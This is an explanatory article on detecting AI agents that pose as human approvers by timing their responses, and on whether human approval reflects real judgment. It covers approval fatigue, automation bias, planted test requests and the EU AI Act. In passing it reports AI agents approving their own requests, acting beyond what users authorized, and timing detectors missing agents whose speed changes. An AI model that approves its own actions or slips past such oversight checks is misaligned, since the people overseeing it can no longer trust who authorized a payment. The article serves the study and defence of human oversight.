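Suppose a person's response times have a median of 8 seconds and an AI agent's have a median of 12. Both are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution, here with a standard deviation σ of 0.6. About two-thirds of the person's times then fall between 4.4 and 14.6 seconds, and about two-thirds of the agent's fall between 6.6 and 21.9. The numbers are invented, but the overlap is realistic for short, familiar requests.

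The test then works like this:

1. For each response time t, calculate how many times more likely it is from the agent than from the person, and take the natural logarithm. With these numbers the result is 1.13 × ln(t ÷ 9.8), in units called nats. It is positive for times above 9.8 seconds and negative for times below.
2. Add it to the account's running total.
3. Stop and decide "AI" if the total reaches an upper threshold, or "person" if it reaches a lower one. Otherwise wait for the next approval.

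The thresholds depend on the errors the firm will accept. If α is the chance of wrongly flagging a person and β is the chance of missing an AI, *DKVE* (2026), a paper on encrypted messaging that uses the same test, gives them as

upper = ln((1 − β)/α), lower = ln(β/(1 − α))

For α = 0.1% and β = 5%, they are 6.86 and −2.99. Here are five approvals from one account, starting with the 21 seconds from the invoice:

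| Response time | Evidence (nats) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 21 seconds | +0.86 | 0.86 |
| 7 seconds | −0.38 | 0.48 |
| 15 seconds | +0.48 | 0.96 |
| 5 seconds | −0.76 | 0.20 |
| 30 seconds | +1.26 | 1.46 |

The agent is 2.4 times as likely as the person to take 21 seconds. If one approval in 1,000 comes from an AI, a 21-second response raises the probability that this one did to about one in 420. A firm that used only response time, with a cutoff that flagged the slowest 1% of human responses, would catch about 5% of the agent's, far below the 95% in the base-rate example.

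Over many approvals, the evidence grows at an average rate of

(ln(12/8))² ÷ (2σ²) = 0.164 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.23 nats per approval

when the agent is answering. A result called Wald's lemma, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* explains, turns this rate into a number of approvals. The average total when the test stops equals the average number of observations times the average evidence from each. With the agent answering, the test stops near 6.86 in 95% of cases and near −2.99 in the other 5%, which averages 6.36. Dividing by 0.23 gives about 28 approvals. Clearing a person takes about 13. The true averages are slightly higher, because the last response usually carries the total a little past the threshold.

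A test that fixed the number of approvals in advance would need about 50 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, so under these assumptions no method can average much below 28 approvals.

How long it takes to collect 28 approvals depends on how many requests the approver handles. A manager with 20 requests a day reaches 28 in about a day and a half, and one with two a week needs 14 weeks. If all 28 were $8,200 invoices, the firm would have paid out about $230,000 before the test produced a result.

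How often a flag on an account is correct also depends on the share of accounts that AIs run. If AIs run one account in 1,000, a flag from this test is correct about half the time, even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If they run one in 100, it is correct about nine times in ten.

That assumes one test per account, but a firm would want to keep monitoring. If it starts a new test each time it clears the manager, it could run about 380 tests over 5,000 approvals a year, and the chance that at least one wrongly flags the manager could be as high as one in three. A related method, the cumulative sum, suits this better. It resets the total to zero whenever the total turns negative and never clears anyone, so it can detect a manager handing the account to an assistant halfway through the year. With the same upper threshold, it would take roughly 30 approvals to detect the change and would raise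 a false alarm once in several thousand approvals.

### When the assumptions fail

All of these numbers are for response times that are independent of each other and come from one of the model's two distributions. *ConSol* (2025), which applies the test to language models' answers, states that the proof of the test's efficiency requires independent, identically distributed observations.

A manager's response times are unlikely to be independent. Tiredness, a slow connection or a batch of complicated invoices can slow all of an afternoon's responses. Suppose the logarithms of any two of the 28 times have a correlation of 0.2. Their average is then about as uncertain as the average of four or five independent ones, but the test would still treat all 28 as independent. It would reach its thresholds on much less evidence than intended and wrongly flag more than 0.1% of people.

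The test's results also depend on which two medians are chosen. *New Sequential Methods for Detecting Portscanners* (2012), about software that probes a network for openings, criticizes the test because analysts choose such values somewhat arbitrarily and because it has no fixed limit on how long it runs. The next table shows how the test with medians of 8 and 12 seconds performs when the account's real median differs from both. The figures use Wald's approximations and keep σ at 0.6.

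| Real median of the account | Chance that the test decides "AI" | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0.1% | 13 |
| 9 seconds | 4% | 27 |
| 9.8 seconds | 30% | 45 |
| 11 seconds | 82% | 39 |
| 12 seconds | 95% | 28 |

If a faster server cuts the agent's median response time from 12 seconds to 9.8, the agent's responses provide no evidence on average, and the test clears the agent about 70% of the time. At 8 seconds, the test almost always clears it. An ordinary software update could do this without anyone intending it, and the firm would see only that its detector had stopped finding anything.

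The same rows apply to honest managers. If a manager's median is 9 seconds instead of 8, the false alarm rate is 4%, about 40 times what the firm planned for. With a median of 12 seconds, the test would misclassify the manager as an AI 95% of the time.

A firm could avoid some of these errors by learning each approver's own median. With σ at 0.6, estimating a median to within 10% (two standard errors) takes about 144 independent approvals. The busy manager would reach that number in seven working days, but someone with two requests a week would need well over a year. Axelsson noted that an intruder can teach a self-learning system to treat the intrusion as normal, and a personal baseline has the same weakness. If an assistant has answered for the manager from the first day, the firm will have built the manager's baseline from the assistant's approvals.

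### People whom a detector would misjudge

Age is the best-measured reason people differ. *Heterogeneous Indicators of Cognitive Performance and Performance Variability Across the Lifespan* (Rutter, Vahia and colleagues, 2020) analyzes data from 10,060 visitors to a research website, aged 10 to 70. In one task, participants reported which way an odd-colored arrow pointed. Their median response time was lowest at age 17 and rose by about 5 ms with each year of age after that.

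Between the ages of 25 and 65, this adds up to about 0.2 seconds. If age adds the same 0.2 seconds to an approval, an 8-second median would change little, but the false alarm rate would still roughly double. If older people instead take about a quarter longer over an approval, as they did over this task, the median would rise to nearly 10 seconds and the test would flag more than one in three of them.

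Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth for approvals. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) lists slower processing, impaired vision, slower movement and greater caution as possible reasons for older people's longer response times. Slower movement would add a fixed amount to a click, but poor vision and caution would also lengthen the reading. Individuals' median times also varied widely in the arrow task, with an average of 869 ms and a standard deviation of 222 ms, so a single standard for all approvers would misjudge some people at any age.

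Equipment and software can change the event stream even more than age does:

- **Assistive technology:** someone who uses a screen reader usually moves through a page with the keyboard, so there is no pointer path. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, and an eye tracker or a switch produces clicks unlike those of a hand on a mouse.
- **Autofill:** a browser or password manager fills a field instantly, as several of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study did.
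- **Remote desktops:** the manager's movements travel over a network before they reach the browser, which may receive fewer of them, or several together.
- **Network delay:** if the service measures from when it sent the page to when the click arrived, a slow connection lengthens every response time. A script in the page can avoid this by timing both events itself.

Studies of agent detection have rarely included groups such as keyboard and screen reader users, so error rates for them are mostly missing. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* included only people using a mouse, so its detectors had no data on people using a keyboard. A detector with a 1% false positive rate across all approvers could therefore still raise a false alarm on nearly every approval by the one manager who uses a screen reader.

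### Timing records as personal data

A detector that learns each approver's habits has to keep a record of them, and that record can contain more than the firm meant to collect. According to *Age Differences in Intra-Individual Variability in Simple and Choice Reaction Time* (Dykiert, Der and colleagues, 2012), a person's response times vary more in neurodegenerative diseases and after traumatic brain injury. Those findings come from controlled tasks. Approval times are so noisy that a firm probably couldn't diagnose anyone from them, but years of typing and pointer data from the same person might reveal more.

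NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to US government services, allow this kind of monitoring. They list timing and typing cadence among the characteristics a service may check for signs of fraud during a session, and note that most such characteristics have privacy implications. An organization that collects or stores them must include them in a privacy risk assessment, which weighs how likely the records are to harm the user and how severe the harm would be.

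NIST expects that the Privacy Act will probably apply when a federal agency stores biometrics centrally, which would require the agency to describe the records in a public notice. NIST calls typing cadence a behavioral biometric, so an agency that stored it could reasonably expect the same requirement. The Privacy Act does not bind private firms, whose obligations depend on where they and their approvers are.

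NIST also says that reusing data for another purpose creates new privacy risks. A firm that times approvals to catch AI agents could easily start using the times to judge how hard its managers work. NIST adds that consent is appropriate only when the person giving it can reasonably assess and accept the risk. A manager who must use the approval page to do the job has little real choice.

The sequential test only has to store a running total, so the service could add each response time to the total and then delete the individual time. But the firm could not then show a flagged manager which approvals had counted against them, or find out whether a slow connection had caused the flag.

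### Stronger proof, review, rejection and accusation

The firm gets about 109 flags a year, and nine in ten are wrong, so how it responds to a flag matters more than another percentage point of recall. Rejecting every flagged approval would block about 100 genuine ones to stop 9 or 10 by an AI, and accusing the approver each time would lead to about 100 false accusations.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma on computer networks. Acting on every signal wastes resources when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. As a compromise, the paper proposes waiting-time policies, under which the operator does not respond to every signal immediately. Waiting makes sense for an account that sends many small requests, but not for one large payment that the firm can't get back.

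NIST's guidelines offer a different middle course. When a service suspects fraud during a session, it should ask the user to authenticate again, end the session, or notify support staff. Asking for stronger proof takes so little time that the firm can tolerate a high share of false alarms. If confirming on a phone takes five seconds, 109 flags would take up about nine minutes a year across the whole firm. The proof has to be something the agent cannot supply, such as a signature from a trusted device. Every approver must also be able to use the method, or the manager with the screen reader will fail the second check as well as the first.

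But timing should not be the only trigger, because an agent the detector misses is never asked for the stronger proof. In the example with medians of 8 and 12 seconds, response time alone would miss about 95% of agent approvals. If one false approval of $8,200 would badly hurt a firm, the firm should require the stronger proof for every payment of that amount. It can then use timing to choose which smaller payments also need it.

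The firm can respond more slowly to evidence that builds up over an account's history. When the running total crosses the upper threshold, the firm can require a trusted device for that account's later approvals and have someone reread the recent payments. It can also compare the approvals with the manager's calendar, since an approval during a flight without internet access is better evidence than any number of slow clicks. The reviewer should ask the manager what changed, because the cause may be a new screen reader, a remote desktop or an assistant that the manager thought was allowed.

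## Does a human response show a human decision?

Even if the firm knows that the manager, not an AI agent, approved the $8,200 invoice, the manager may have clicked without reading it, or read only the line where an AI recommended approval. Some managers might paste every request into a chatbot and press whichever button it suggests. In these cases, the approval gate verifies that a person was present but not that they used their judgment, so whether it has worked depends on which of these the firm wants to verify.

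### Presence or judgment

The main argument for verifying presence is that a firm can do it. A firm can check whether a signature from a trusted device is valid, but nobody can observe how carefully someone thought about an invoice. Checking presence also prevents an agent from approving its own requests, as agents did in the wallet experiment by Breckenridge and colleagues. It also identifies someone the firm can later ask to explain the payment.

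Some approvals also depend more on authority than on skill. People spending their own money are free to approve a purchase without reading the details, and an AI that judged the purchase better would still have no right to consent for them. Anthropic faced a version of this problem with auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides many of the permission requests that its coding agent, Claude Code, would otherwise send to users. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

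A firm that wants approvers to catch bad payments has reason to verify that they exercised judgment, because approving a request without reading it lets through the same payments as a forged approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of AI systems wears down the skills an overseer needs. Even the accountability argument is open to dispute. Nispel, an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that when approval becomes a reflexive click, it is hard to say who was responsible for a failure.

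A firm that sets a limit on its agent's payments probably needs the decision to come from someone with authority over the money, and needs that person to look at the invoice. Checking that a person is present cannot establish that they looked at it. Even the strongest trusted-device guarantee, which stops managers from giving an agent the power to approve, does not stop them from asking an AI which button to press.

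### Approval fatigue

Most of the data on how people handle frequent requests comes from coding agents, because they may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to such requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

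An approval rate of 97% does not prove that users were careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve just as many. The same users did reject 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and testers refused just six of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0%, with the classifier alone, to 89.6%.

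The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, testers who clicked quickly may have reached more prompts, which could also explain the lower rate. The testers also had no code or money at risk, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with its classifier. A manager responsible for an $8,200 payment might be more careful, but could do much better than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% and still miss many dangerous requests.

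In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

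People who see many warnings still heed some of them. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about website certificates, but only about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. The design and subject of a warning matter too, so a firm may get more attention for a few serious requests than for hundreds of minor ones.

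### Attentive people who miss the problem

Some bad approvals happen because the request leaves out what the approver needs to know. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. An approver could read the whole command and still not know what it would do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much approvers benefit from better information. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and split the volunteers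 evenly among four approval pages.

| What the page showed | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

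More information probably explains most of the improvement. The fourth page did better than the third, but the data are also compatible with no difference. Even with every relevant fact on the page, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had much more reason to expect a problem than a manager who sees one bad invoice in a thousand.

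People are also poor judges of their own reviews. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The programmers found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the failures with a valid rating, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display made people faster at finding an agent's errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Asking the manager to tick a box marked "I have reviewed this invoice" would therefore add little.

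*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. The percentages may not apply to invoices, but it would be surprising if managers caught nearly everything when people in all these tests missed so much.

### Following an AI's recommendation

A manager who reads the invoice may still give too much weight to an AI's opinion of it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Estimates of its size vary widely.

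An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

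Other experiments found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct first judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change that rate but made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a rate of 9.0% for the general public and 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

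These studies count different things. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the low mammography scores cover only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. In both studies with low rates, participants also answered before they saw the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own. An approval page could therefore hide the agent's recommendation until the manager has recorded a view, though this would add a step.

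The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A page that lets the manager approve with one click but requires a written explanation for a refusal would create the same problem.

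### What response times add

An approval that comes faster than a person could read the request rules out a proper review, whoever clicked, although timing cannot show what the manager thought. A firm can also check for inattention by comparing approval times for requests of different lengths. At an average reading speed, a 400-word request takes about 88 seconds longer to read than a 50-word one. If the manager typically spends 10 seconds on the long requests and 9 on the short ones, they cannot be reading the whole text. Even if the times for each length had a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the firm could measure the gap to within about 27 seconds (two standard errors) from 10 requests of each length, which is precise enough to show that the expected 88-second difference is missing.

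An experienced manager may check the same four fields on every invoice, however much text surrounds them, so similar response times for long and short requests can have an innocent explanation. The firm can also compare response times by difficulty. Similar times are harder to explain when one invoice is routine and the other has new bank details, unless the manager already knew about the change.

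A slow response is poor evidence that the reviewer was careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through a combined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents and compared each person's earlier and later reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the median time from code submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, averaging 1.01 per review in their first tenth of reviews and 0.79 in their last. Most likely, the code waited longer in a queue and then reviewers gave it less attention.

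Better code could also explain part of the rise in approvals, since the agents received updates during the study. But the long delays did not come with more detailed reviews. A firm that measured only response time would have thought its reviewers were becoming more careful.

Time spent on the task itself is more informative. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They spent 62% of the time without typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they didn't. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two outcomes. The programmers may well have been reading and thinking during the pauses, but they were in a laboratory with a task to finish, whereas a manager may pause for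 reasons unrelated to the request.

Timing also becomes weaker evidence once managers learn that the firm questions quick approvals, because they can open the request, wait a minute and click.

### Planted test requests

A firm can measure attention more directly by planting requests that the approver should refuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding synthetic failures or replays of near misses to the approval stream and counting how many the overseers catch. Before a near miss is replayed, someone with enough time and resources has to work out the right answer. In the invoice example, the firm could submit a bill with a familiar supplier's name and the wrong bank account. The payment service must be able to identify the test bill so that it sends no money if the manager approves it.

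The share caught is an estimate of how often the manager would catch similar problems. If the manager catches a share p of n tests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A manager who catches 14 of 20 tests has a measured catch rate of 70%, plus or minus 20 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. With 100 tests and the same catch rate, the margin shrinks to 9 points. If 1% of requests are tests, a manager who gets 20 requests a day sees about 50 tests a year and needs two years to reach 100. A manager who gets two requests a week sees about one test a year. A firm with 10,000 approvals a year would run 100 tests, enough for a rough estimate of the firm's overall catch rate but not of any one manager's.

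A few tests can expose severe inattention, because a manager who would catch half of them has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row. Confirming good performance takes many more, since a manager has to catch 29 in a row before the firm can be 95% confident that their true catch rate is above 90%.

These numbers all depend on which problems the firm plants. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of hidden defects that programmers resolved ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A firm could therefore change its score greatly by planting easier or harder problems, and it should keep the mix constant if it wants to compare years. Because a manager who refuses every request would pass every test, the firm also has to track how many genuine requests the manager refuses.

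Tests can distort the behavior they measure. Managers may learn to recognize them, or may delay an urgent payment because they mistake it for a test. Frequent tests also expose managers to more bad requests than usual, which may make them more watchful.

The evidence is mixed on whether that extra watchfulness lasts. Programmers in the same study resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks were not identical. But after the researchers showed participants their first-round results, they resolved 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. Practice may explain some of that increase, but the result gives firms a reason to tell managers how they did.

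Planted tests measure how good a decision is but don't show who made it. Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands and the human testers caught 13.6%, so a manager who secretly passed every request to an AI might score much higher than one who reviewed the requests personally. A firm that rewarded high scores and never checked whether managers made the decisions themselves would encourage them to delegate to an AI.

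### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that "natural persons" (human beings, not companies) can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The system's design must enable overseers to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Article 26*, also in the Commission's text, requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

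A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organization may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 amendment, published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but set new dates for it:

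- **December 2, 2027**, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the Article 14 requirements for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. An agent that pays supplier invoices is probably not a high-risk system, in which case Article 14 would not cover the manager's approval.

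Article 14 does not require a signature, a presence check or any other evidence of who responded, even though an AI agent that approved its own actions could not count as the natural person the law refers to. The closest requirement is in the European Commission's *Article 12*, which says that logs for remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified a match. It does not specify how to confirm that those people acted, so a log that took their names from a login would leave the same doubt as the manager's click.

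The standard for judgment is just as unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining effective oversight is an open challenge and that compliance tests are likely to be complex. Planted requests could provide some of the missing evidence, but Article 14 does not require them.
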